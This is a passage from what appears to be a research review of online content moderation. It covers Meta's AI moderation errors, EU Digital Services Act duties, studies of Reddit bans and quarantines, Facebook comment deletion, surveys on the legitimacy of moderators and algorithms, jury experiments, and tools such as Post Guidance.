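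A shared system can also fail everywhere at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A bad AutoModerator pattern would normally affect only the subreddit that used it and any others that copied it.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its latest AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It also reports that employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that staff cuts have made errors harder to correct. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average improvement can hide worse results in a particular language. Meta says its AI now covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how well the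 AI judges content in each language. Error rates for each language would help resolve the question.

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes recent restrictions on the campaign of Brazil's Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Automated mistakes can therefore affect prominent users during an election, but three cases are too few to tell whether such mistakes are becoming more common.

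Meta says that people make the final decision when users appeal a disabled account. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who appeal a mistaken ban often encounter only more AI. Perhaps many appeals never reach a person, in which case people seldom make the final decision.

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore posts it has removed or remove posts it has left up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board ordered the removal of a fake video that Meta had left up, because it contained hate speech against refugees. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and had committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could. The Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts. This review may do more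 for users than single rulings, since no board could hear even a small fraction of the cases that Meta's systems decide.

### Who is legally answerable

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, places its moderation duties on the companies and organisations that provide online services. Article 14 requires a provider to explain in its terms what restrictions it places on users' content and how it moderates, including any use of algorithms and human review. The provider must enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights.

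Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give reasons when it removes content, makes it less visible or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual basis, the ways to challenge it, and any use of automation in making it. Some cases are exempt, such as high-volume deceptive advertising.

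Meta clearly has these duties for its own enforcement in the EU. Article 20 also bars larger platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means, so an AI-only appeals process would break the law there.

The administrator of a Mastodon server is easy to identify as its provider, but the Act covers services normally provided for payment, so a hobby server without advertising or fees may fall outside it. If a small server is covered, Articles 14 and 17 apply to it, even though the Act exempts small businesses from having to run a formal complaints system.

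The EU's Digital Services Act is harder to apply to volunteer moderators, because neither Article 14 nor Article 17 mentions them. The Act defines content moderation as activities "undertaken by providers". On a narrow reading, a subreddit moderator who removes a joke under a local rule isn't the provider, so Reddit owes the author no statement of reasons. On the same reading, the Wikimedia Foundation wouldn't have to explain each edit that volunteers undo.

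A broader reading starts from Reddit's own terms. Its Content Policy tells users to follow community rules, so breaking a local rule arguably breaks the platform's terms too. Reddit also gives moderators the power to remove posts and can reverse their actions. If that is enough to make Reddit responsible for their removals, it has to ensure that authors receive reasons, even when a volunteer would prefer to remove a comment silently.

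Rules Hub strengthens the broader reading. When it removes a post automatically, a volunteer has written the rule and chosen the action, but Reddit's system determines that the post breaks the rule, so it is hard to argue that Reddit played no part in the decision. The moderator may also be unable to explain the decision beyond what the logs show, while Reddit can examine the model and its instructions.

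## Studies of platform-wide enforcement

Members of r/fatpeoplehate posted photographs of overweight people to ridicule them, and the forum's rules prohibited "fat sympathy". A model that learned from the moderators' decisions or followed the rules would have left up the abuse and removed the kind replies. Enforcing the forum's standards more accurately would therefore have made things worse for the people in the photographs, who, unlike those in r/RoastMe, had not asked to be ridiculed.

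Reddit closed the forum in June 2015. Researchers have used that decision and later ones to test whether platform action reduces abuse or only moves it elsewhere. Reddit's staff chose which communities to close or restrict, so the Reddit studies are evidence about a common standard, not about how well AI applies one.

### The 2015 bans

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied the closure of r/fatpeoplehate and of r/CoonTown, a smaller forum devoted to racist abuse of Black people. They followed the 22,211 accounts that had posted at least five times in r/fatpeoplehate and the 3,347 that had done so in r/CoonTown.

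Reddit users in general might have changed their behaviour that summer, so the researchers paired each account with a similar one that had not posted in the banned forum. The comparison accounts came from other subreddits that the forum's members used and were similar in account age, karma and number of posts. The researchers then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences, which cancels out any change the two groups shared.

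To measure hate speech, the researchers found words that were unusually common in the banned forums and checked by hand which ones people mostly used hatefully. Before the ban, r/CoonTown's members used 4.0 more of these words per 1,000 than the paired accounts did, and afterwards they used 0.8 more.

| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/CoonTown |
|---|---|---|
| Members who stopped posting on Reddit | 21% | 19% |
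| Paired accounts that stopped posting | 10% | 16% |
| Fall in the gap, hand-checked words | 91% | 81% |
| Fall in the gap, longer unchecked list | 82% | 59% |

These falls overstate how much people changed, because the figures from before the bans include what members wrote inside the banned forums. Suppose a member wrote 20 comments a month in one of those forums, 10 of them containing hateful words, and 80 elsewhere on Reddit, 1 of them containing hateful words. Closing the forum would reduce the amount of abuse on Reddit and cut the member's rate from 11% to 1.25%, a fall of nearly 90%, even if the member behaved exactly as before on the rest of the site.

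The bans might also have sent abusive users into other communities. Former members at least doubled their posting in many other subreddits (1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate). The researchers found no significant rise in hateful words there, from either the newcomers or existing members. Some people who had mocked strangers without permission on r/fatpeoplehate moved to r/RoastMe, where people volunteer to be mocked.

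Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that existing norms and moderators in these communities may have restrained the newcomers. If so, the ban worked partly because other communities were already well moderated. The result for r/CoonTown is less reassuring, since most of its members moved to subreddits such as r/The_Donald, where racist posts were already a known problem.

### The larger ban of 2020

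In June 2020 Reddit banned hateful content and closed about 2,000 subreddits, but did not suspend their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, examined nearly all public Reddit comments from that year. Unlike the 2015 study, theirs excluded all comments from the closed subreddits, so the closures could not lower its figures simply by removing those comments.

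Former members of the banned forums used about 20% fewer slurs on the rest of Reddit after the ban, relative to other users. Most of the drop remained when the researchers compared people commenting in the same discussion, so it did not come mainly from members moving to politer forums. Apart from a brief spike after the announcement, former members did not reply to one another more often elsewhere on Reddit, which suggests that they did not rebuild their communities there.

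Di Lizia and Shevchenko think the most likely explanation is that habits from the banned forums had been affecting how members wrote elsewhere. That would weaken the case for leaving such a forum to its own standards, because some of the harm would fall on other communities. But the researchers have not tested this explanation directly, and a count of slurs misses hateful comments that contain none.

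Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*. They followed regular users of 15 of the largest banned subreddits and scored their comments elsewhere on Reddit with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. Average toxicity fell by 4.1% among those who stayed. Toxicity scores also count ordinary swearing and rudeness, which Reddit had not banned, so a smaller drop is unsurprising.

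Some users became more toxic, which the average does not show. About 5% of those who stayed had their toxicity score rise by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the average score was only about 0.14. These users did not generally post more or attract more attention, which limited the damage.

The two studies disagree about whether the ban drove people away. Cima and colleagues report that 15.6% of the regulars stopped commenting, compared with about 2% of users from r/AskReddit, r/politics and r/worldnews. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no difference in departures between people who had commented in banned forums and other Reddit users. Differences in which users the studies compared could explain much of the disagreement. Committed members had more reason to leave than people who had commented once, and a comparison group drawn from all of Reddit includes many casual users who would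 have left anyway.

### Communities that moved to their own sites

A drop in abuse on Reddit matters less if the abuse continues on another site. Some r/fatpeoplehate members regrouped on Voat, a rival to Reddit, where the 2015 study found 1,536 matching usernames. The study concluded that Reddit's actions "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful".

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that built their own websites. r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women and society for their lack of a partner, moved when Reddit banned it in November 2017. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved in February 2020, when Reddit stopped most of its members from posting.

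The researchers fitted one trend line to the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, leaving out the 15 days on either side. The table shows the jump between the two lines as a percentage of the average before the move.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Toxic share of posts about the community's usual targets | +42% | No significant change |

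Activity per person rose because the most committed members were the ones who moved. Most accounts with the same name on both sites posted less after the move. Among the 8,651 accounts the researchers matched for r/The_Donald, the typical drop was about 43%.

The rise in toxicity at r/The_Donald's new site complicates the apparent success of bans. A larger share of the posts that mentioned its usual targets, including Democrats, leftists and transgender people, was toxic. The number of toxic posts about these targets probably still fell, because the new site had 55% fewer posts. If the same share of posts mentioned these targets as before, the new site would have carried about 36% fewer such posts, even with a toxic share 42% higher. But people who followed the community to the new site found it harsher, and Reddit's rules did not apply there.

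Two cases are too few to establish what usually happens. Both communities had leaders who organised the move and public sites that researchers could read. A group that scattered into private chats would be much harder to study, and it might become milder or more extreme.

### Quarantines

Ostrom recommended graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. Reddit can quarantine a forum as a step short of banning it. A quarantine hides the forum from searches and the front page and makes visitors click past a warning, but members can still post.

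*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in 2018 and r/The_Donald in 2019. It compared each forum's activity in the six months before and after its quarantine with activity in 100 other subreddits the forum's members used.

After Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald, the number of new users fell by 79.5% and 58%, respectively. Posting also fell by about half in r/TheRedPill but did not change significantly in r/The_Donald. Existing members used misogynistic or racist words about as often as before. Reddit had hoped that a quarantine would encourage communities to police themselves, but these two showed little sign of doing so. A quarantine therefore mainly protects people who might otherwise come across the forum, and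 does much less for the people its members abuse.

*Make Reddit Great Again* (2022) also examined the quarantine of r/The_Donald, including its effect on the quality of the news articles members shared. Cima and colleagues reviewed research on the forum's quarantine and later restrictions, and report that activity and toxicity fell, but political polarisation rose and the news shared became less accurate. The restrictions stopped most members from posting, which may be why this research found a drop in activity that the study of the quarantine alone did not.

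### Violations that moderators leave up

Few communities are dedicated to abuse. More commonly, a community's moderators forbid personal attacks but miss most of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* estimated how often this happens in 97 large subreddits by counting violations of the eight macro norms.

The researchers could not check millions of comments by hand, so they trained a classifier for each subreddit and flagged any comment that at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would remove. They set this threshold low enough to catch nearly all violations, so it also flagged many comments that broke no norm. Trained annotators then read a sample of the flagged comments to estimate what share were violations.

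In r/videos, for example, the classifiers flagged about 25% of the comments that had stayed up, and annotators judged about a fifth of the flagged comments to be violations, which is 5% of all the comments that had stayed up. About 1% of the unflagged comments were also violations, which adds 0.75 percentage points, for a total of roughly 5.8%. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times on random resamples of their data to find the margin of error.

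Across the 97 subreddits, 6.25% of the comments left up between May 2016 and March 2017 broke a macro norm, as did 4.28% of those left up in December 2020. Moderators removed only 4.9% of all violations in the earlier period and 10.5% in the later one.

Moderators did not enforce every norm equally. In the earlier period they removed about 26% of comments that abused or criticised moderators, but only 4% of those containing misogynistic or vulgar slurs. The 26% figure is rough because such comments were rare, but the gap is large. A model trained on these decisions could learn to remove abuse of moderators more readily than misogynistic slurs.

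Some of the comments left up were probably acceptable where they appeared, since political and pornographic subreddits tolerate things that others do not. Leaving out those 17 subreddits lowered the 2016 estimate only to 5.26%. Annotators also read each comment without the surrounding conversation, so they may have mistaken some friendly insults for attacks and missed hostile remarks that looked harmless.

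Subreddits with more moderators per comment had fewer violations, which suggests that a shortage of moderators is part of the problem. The researchers recommend better tools for finding harmful comments and do not blame the volunteers. A platform could supply a shared classifier for the macro norms and leave the rest to each community's moderators.

### Automatic deletion on Facebook

Deleting a comment might discourage its author from breaking the rules again, or it might provoke more abuse. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) tested both possibilities on 412 million Facebook comments by adults in the United States. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

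Facebook's system scored each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to break the company's policy on violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, the system hid the comment from the default view. If it passed a higher threshold, the system deleted the comment and warned its author.

People who post threats differ from those who don't, so comparing all deleted comments with all others would show little about the effect of deletion. The researchers looked only at comments scoring close to the deletion threshold. Suppose that threshold is 0.90. Comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 are almost identical, but the system usually deletes only the second. Which side of the threshold such a comment falls on is close to chance, as in a randomised experiment.

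Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold because of user reports and left up some above it because of other checks. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. If that chance rose from 20% to 60%, and later violations fell by an average of 0.04 per user, a deletion would reduce later violations by an average of 0.04 ÷ 0.4, or 0.1.

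Among people with no recent violations, having a comment deleted led to 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next week. Similar users just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so the deletion cut later rule-breaking by about half. These users also wrote fewer comments that week, which explains part of the drop. After four weeks the effect on how much they wrote had faded, but they were still breaking the rules less often.

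Deletion also affected other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting a comment led to about 0.9 fewer later violations, against an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. Most of the drop remained when the researchers excluded later comments by the original commenter. They found no significant effect in longer threads, or from hiding a comment instead of deleting it.

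The study counted only comments that Facebook hid or deleted as violations, so a user who learned to phrase threats less obviously would appear to have reformed. It also measured the effect only for comments near the thresholds, and deleting milder comments might cause more resentment and prevent less harm.

### The case for a minimum

These interventions dealt mainly with harassment, hate speech and incitement to violence, which almost anyone would include in a platform's minimum standards. The results support having such standards and a duty to enforce them when local moderators cannot or will not. The 2020 ban on some communities also reduced slurs in others, a benefit no single subreddit could have produced.

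None of the studies tested a common standard for everything else. A finding that Facebook users post fewer threats after a deletion is no reason for r/AskHistorians to allow jokes or for r/RoastMe to become as polite as r/ChangeMyView. Strict local rules may even help enforce the shared ones. In the prevalence study, 0.9% of the comments left up in r/AskHistorians broke a macro norm, compared with 14.5% in r/politics, though the difference in subject must explain some of that gap.

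Enforcing a community's own rules can also work. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that earlier research on r/ChangeMyView found that users there also broke fewer rules after volunteer moderators removed their comments. Reliable enforcement may deter users regardless of who wrote the rule.

### Predicting which communities will need intervention

Habib and colleagues found that Reddit usually acted against dangerous communities only after bad publicity, and tested whether a model could identify these communities sooner. The model used changes in a subreddit's members and topics, and could often predict months ahead that the subreddit would come to resemble those Reddit had banned.

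False alarms are a serious risk because so few communities ever need a ban. If 200 of 100,000 active subreddits were heading for a ban, a model that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would make 160 correct flags and 998 wrong ones, so about six out of seven flags would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a flag only prompts an employee to read the forum. It would be much worse if a flag triggered an automatic quarantine, since the two quarantines studied cut the number of new users by more than half.

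If Reddit mostly banned communities that had attracted press coverage, a model trained on those bans may learn to recognise the kind of forum that journalists write about and overlook abusive forums that the press has not covered.

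## What users and moderators accept: surveys, interviews and field experiments

Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a rule or decision, but they cannot establish justified legitimacy, which depends on whether people have good reason to accept it. Members of r/fatpeoplehate, for example, may have been quite satisfied with moderators who removed every kind comment about the people in the forum's photographs. Their satisfaction would not have justified the forum's rules, because the people being ridiculed had no say in them.

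Perceived legitimacy matters because people who respect an institution tend to comply even with decisions they dislike. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bush v. Gore, which decided the 2000 US presidential election. People complied quickly, and the Supreme Court lost no measurable standing. Any moderation model will also make unpopular decisions, so whoever runs it has a practical reason to care how people see the process.

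### Rules and members' opinions of their moderators

Leibmann and colleagues compared the rules in their large Reddit sample with what members wrote about how moderators ran their communities. An automated process picked out posts and comments about governance and discarded those about other communities. A language model then labeled the remaining 3.8 million as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 11% were positive, 57% neutral and 32% negative.

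The researchers then compared communities that had a given type of rule with communities that did not. News communities, for example, are especially likely to have rules about links, and their members may also complain more or less than others, so the researchers gave news communities less weight in the group with link rules and more weight in the group without them. They adjusted for community size in the same way.

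| Type or wording of rule | Opinion of moderators where communities had it |
|---|---|
| Post format, tags, advertising, or voting and commenting | More positive and less negative |
| Who may take part | More positive |
| Illegal content, the content of posts, or karma | More positive and more negative, with less in between |
| Mentions bans or organised raids on other communities | Less positive and more negative |
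| Tells members what to do | More positive |
| Tells members what not to do | More negative |

The differences were small. In communities with rules about who may take part, the positive share was 1.83 percentage points higher, at roughly 13% instead of 11%.

Companies rarely write platform-wide rules about post formats or tags, so these results fit the argument that local rules serve communities well. But the results are correlations, and attentive moderators may both write careful formatting rules and answer complaints politely, in which case members would like those moderators even without the rules. The researchers adjusted only for size and topic, and acknowledge that other differences, such as how much moderators remove, probably matter.

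The measure also misses people who left and complaints that moderators deleted. Leibmann and colleagues consider deleted complaints a minor problem because an earlier check found that discussion of governance made up less than 1% of removed content. But if moderators had removed 100 million comments, 1% would be a million, which is a lot compared with the 3.8 million that survived. Moderators in the 2016 data on macro norms removed abuse and criticism of themselves especially often, so a community may look contented partly because its moderators delete criticism.

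Leibmann and colleagues also examined 6,645 occasions when a community added a rule. Among comments about governance, the positive share rose by 0.61 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.77, compared with the year before. Opinion returned to its earlier level after about six months. Moderators often add a rule after an incident, so opinion might have recovered anyway as people forgot the incident. The researchers suggest instead that members like to see moderators responding to them. If so, even a model that enforced the new rule perfectly would not make the improvement last.

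### Who people want to decide

Pan and colleagues tested whether people's acceptance of a moderation decision depends on who made it. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about real posts that might break Facebook's rules on hate speech, violence or misinformation. The researchers randomly varied whether each post had supposedly stayed up and whether the decision had supposedly come from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions, including whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score with a 20-point range.

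Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants' agreement with the decision mattered much more, as scores differed by about 7.4 points between those who agreed most and those who agreed least. Replacing an algorithm with experts would therefore do little to satisfy someone who felt strongly that the decision was wrong. The researchers deliberately chose divisive posts, so these results may not apply to routine removals such as spam.

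When participants compared the four processes, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34% called it the least trustworthy and 30% the most trustworthy. Some critics said that an algorithm could not understand the context and subtleties of human language. Some supporters attached conditions, such as a fair design, checks on its decisions or an appeal to a person. Only two of the 28 people who trusted the algorithm most mentioned an appeal, so the study is weak evidence of how many users want one.

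About 42% of participants also said in some form that groups were more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators. This worry applies to volunteer moderators as well as contractors, since one moderator often decides alone to remove a post in a subreddit.

A much larger survey reached similar conclusions about experts and algorithms. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), 3,000 Americans rated panels that would decide whether online content was "harmfully misleading". The researchers asked them to suppose they disagreed with the panel's decision, because acceptance is most in doubt then. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for panels whose members did not discuss the case. The three panels of ordinary people each had three members, who did not have to pass a test.

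| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced panel of ordinary people | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative panel of ordinary people | 3.4 |
| Users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

The algorithm scored only 0.2 points higher than a coin flip. Panels of ordinary people scored higher when they had 30 members instead of 3, when the members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when the members could discuss the case. With all three features, a nationally representative panel matched the subject experts' score of 4.2. Increasing the panel from 30 members to 3,000 made no difference.

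Republicans rated the best panels of ordinary people higher than the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the expert panels. A company that picked one type of panel for the whole platform would therefore please some users more than others, which is an argument for letting communities choose.

But neither survey shows how people feel about volunteer moderators. Pan and colleagues left them out because they thought community moderation could only be judged alongside a community's own norms. Martel and colleagues' panels consisted of users chosen at random from a platform like Facebook, who might know nothing about the community whose post they were judging. An experienced moderator of r/AskHistorians knows the forum's customs and perhaps the history being discussed, so members might see them as closer to an expert.

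The surveys also described the algorithm only in general terms. Martel and colleagues collected their answers in summer 2023, before many people had much experience of language models. People might be more willing to accept a model that cites a community's rule, explains its decision and lets a person reverse it. Martel and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people came to trust AI more after discussing a conspiracy theory with GPT-4, although a pleasant conversation is quite different from having your own post removed.

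### When users act as the jury

In 2020, Fan and Zhang had 82 people judge cases in online juries of six and compare the juries with a decision made by a platform. Participants rated the juries as fairer, more trustworthy and more legitimate, but not more effective. More than half liked the platform's decision least of the options they tried. Having the power to decide cases may have influenced their ratings, and people whose posts were judged might have rated the juries differently.

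Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, repeated part of this experiment and compared the juries with real subreddit moderators. Their jurors were politically active Reddit users, grouped with others of similar views. Each group had six minutes to discuss a political post and its comments, and could punish someone only if all its members agreed.

The jurors generally thought the process was fair, but they removed very few posts. Liberal juries removed 6 where subreddit moderators had removed 76, and conservative juries removed 2 where moderators had removed 72.

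Some of this gap comes from the design. The researchers left out clearly harmful posts, and requiring unanimity made removal harder. They also gave the jurors a general definition of toxic content instead of each subreddit's rules, and 8 of the 30 jurors who completed the final survey asked for clearer rules. Still, the jurors marked as acceptable more than 90% of what they saw, so disagreement alone can't explain why they removed so little. A model trained on their decisions would leave up almost everything, even though the jurors considered the process fair.

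Other participants then spent two weeks reading posts moderated by either the juries or the subreddits' moderators. Their opinions of the content did not differ significantly between the two. This gives some support to lighter moderation, but two weeks is too short to show what happens to a forum once its users learn that it rarely removes anything.

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, changed jurors' pseudonyms so that they did not realise they had worked together before. Micek and Solovey report that the study found juries could make consistent decisions. However, a consistent jury can still apply a standard that is not the community's.

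### Posting the rules in r/science

Field experiments measure what people do in real communities rather than what they say about hypothetical decisions in surveys. In 2016, r/science had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who removed nearly half of the comments from newcomers. Some moderators worried that posting strict rules would discourage people from joining in.

Matias (2016) tested this with the moderators' help in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*. Over 29 days, software randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would have a message at the top. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message welcomed readers and said that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice. The moderators altered the page so that they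 could not see which discussions had the message.

Posting the rules increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70% on average and raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules by about 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 52.5%. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* suggests that newcomers commented more because they felt more confident that their comments would be acceptable and would not attract abuse, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

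The message may not have reduced the moderators' work, and Matias notes that total removals may have increased. Suppose discussions without the message would have drawn 100 comments from newcomers, 53 of them acceptable and 47 not. At the average rates, the same discussions with the message would draw 170 comments, about 103 of them acceptable and 67 not. Moderators would have to remove a smaller share of newcomers' comments, but the number removed would rise by about 40%.

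The software recorded only people who commented, so it couldn't show whether the message changed how people behaved or attracted more careful people. The results also cover all kinds of removals, from jokes to abuse, and don't show how much harassment the message prevented.

More general appeals have been less successful. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven kinds of messages, including reminders of social norms and appeals to empathy, on 4,081 people using a simulated news feed. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Perhaps the r/science message worked because it named the comments that its moderators would remove. But the studies used very different settings and measured different behaviour, so they can't show that local detail made the difference.

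### Guidance while people write

Reddit's Post Guidance tool applies a community's rules before a user submits a post. Moderators write a pattern and a message for it. When a draft matches the pattern, or lacks something the moderators require, the tool shows the message and can block the post until its author changes it. Someone who forgets the question mark in an r/AskReddit title can add it straight away instead of finding out later that AutoModerator has removed the post.

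Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who included two Reddit employees, tested the tool in 2023 with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits. They randomly gave about half of the users access to it and followed each user for 28 days. The table compares the two groups.

| Outcome | Change with Post Guidance |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13.0% |
| Posts that stayed up | +5.8% |
| Removals by AutoModerator | −34.9% |
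| Reports from other users | −9.4% |
| Removals by moderators | +2.7% (not significant) |
| Comments received on posts | +28.6% |
| Days active in the community | −1.4% (not significant) |

Users with the tool submitted fewer posts, but 53% of their posts stayed up, compared with 43% for users without it. Moderators spend time checking AutoModerator's removals and other users' reports, so the tool probably reduced their work. Experienced members of a community benefited about as much as newcomers, which suggests that the tool did more than teach newcomers the rules.

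The number of posts that moderators removed themselves did not fall. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think this is because the tool persuaded some people to fix or abandon a bad post but showed others how to rephrase one so that AutoModerator would miss it. Among users who submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those with the tool. This comparison is less reliable than the main results because the tool had already affected who submitted a post.

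The gain in comments may also shrink once everyone has the tool, because improved posts competed for attention during the experiment with posts written without help. Other communities might see smaller benefits, since the 33 subreddits had volunteered or accepted an invitation, and Reddit employees helped some of their moderators write good rules.

Post Guidance used simple patterns, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding machine learning so that it could handle rules such as "Be kind". A mistaken warning from a language model would be easier to correct than a mistaken removal, since the author could reword the post at once. Blocking posts is riskier because, if a model wrongly blocks a draft and its author gives up, there is no removed post for a moderator to restore and no record of the mistake among the removals.

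### Why moderators adopt rules and tools

Moderators write some rules for reasons other than solving a problem. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* draws on interviews with 40 leaders of subreddits, Fandom wikis (reference sites written by fans) and servers in the Fediverse, the network that includes Mastodon. These leaders used rules to control behaviour, but also to show how their community differed from others and to gain standing among those communities.

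A model that enforces every written rule could misapply rules like these. For example, a forum for advanced climbers might ban beginners' questions mainly to set itself apart from a larger climbing forum. Its moderators might be happy to leave up a beginner's question that started a good discussion, but the model would remove it.

The interviews also help explain why written rules become outdated. Leaders changed rules when a community grew or shrank, but only if they had time. Changes also depended on whether members could give feedback and how well they got on with their leaders. A tired moderator can easily ignore an outdated rule, but a model will keep enforcing it until someone finds time to edit it. The researchers deliberately chose communities with similar rules, so copying and comparison between communities may be more common in their sample than elsewhere.

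In a separate study based on fieldwork with Reddit moderators, Matias found three descriptions of their role. Moderators described themselves as unpaid workers when complaining to companies, and as public-spirited volunteers when explaining to themselves why they did the work. Members with a grievance were more likely to call them oligarchs. Matias argues that none of these descriptions is enough by itself.

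Each description suggests a different test for an AI tool. An unpaid worker would want it to save time. A volunteer who sees moderation as a public service may want to keep the difficult judgements and delegate only the routine ones. A member who thinks the moderators are oligarchs gains nothing from a tool that carries out the moderators' wishes more efficiently.

Moderators also need to see what a tool is doing, which was difficult with AutoModerator. The logs and review queue in Reddit's Rules Hub let moderators keep some control, as long as checking the model takes less time than moderating without it.

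### Reasons, appeals and the source of the rule

Some of this evidence supports local rules, since showing people a community's own requirements led to more acceptable contributions in both field experiments. But people who support a rule may still dislike how moderators apply it, as Koshy and colleagues found in r/ChangeMyView. Members could also dislike how a model applies its instructions, even if every member approved of the instructions themselves.

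People whose posts are removed often don't know why. Micek and Solovey cite research in which moderators gave no feedback on 69% of the Reddit removals examined. They also cite a survey of Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Most disagreed with the decision, and some were confused or angry.

Explanations seem to improve how users respond to moderation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe earlier studies in which users behaved better after receiving an explanation for a removal, and were more likely to post again if they thought the removal was fair. The Justice Collaboratory's *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals* also advises platforms to explain their decisions, because people are then more likely to respect a decision they disagree with. Explanations would help companies and volunteer moderators equally, since an explanation can be clear whoever wrote the rule,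 but Huang's warning about persuasive explanations applies to both.

Users do not always accept human moderators from their own community either. *Factors Influencing Online Mental Health Forum Use* reports that people from ethnic minority backgrounds in the United Kingdom felt safe when moderators dealt with racist or rude comments, but some stopped using forums whose moderators seemed unfair or banned members without warning. One described moderators as "little dictators" who removed posts by people they disliked. Some participants particularly trusted moderators who were qualified health professionals, partly because those moderators had to follow professional ethics. In that setting, expertise and outside accountability could matter more than being an ordinary member of the forum.

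None of these studies varied whose rule a decision enforced while keeping the decision the same, so they can't show whether people care more about where a rule comes from or how moderators apply it. A community could test this with its own removal notices. For posts that broke both a local rule and the platform's policy, it could randomize which one the notice cites, whether it gives a specific reason, and whether it offers human review. It could then compare how many users appealed, how many came back, and how many broke the rules again.
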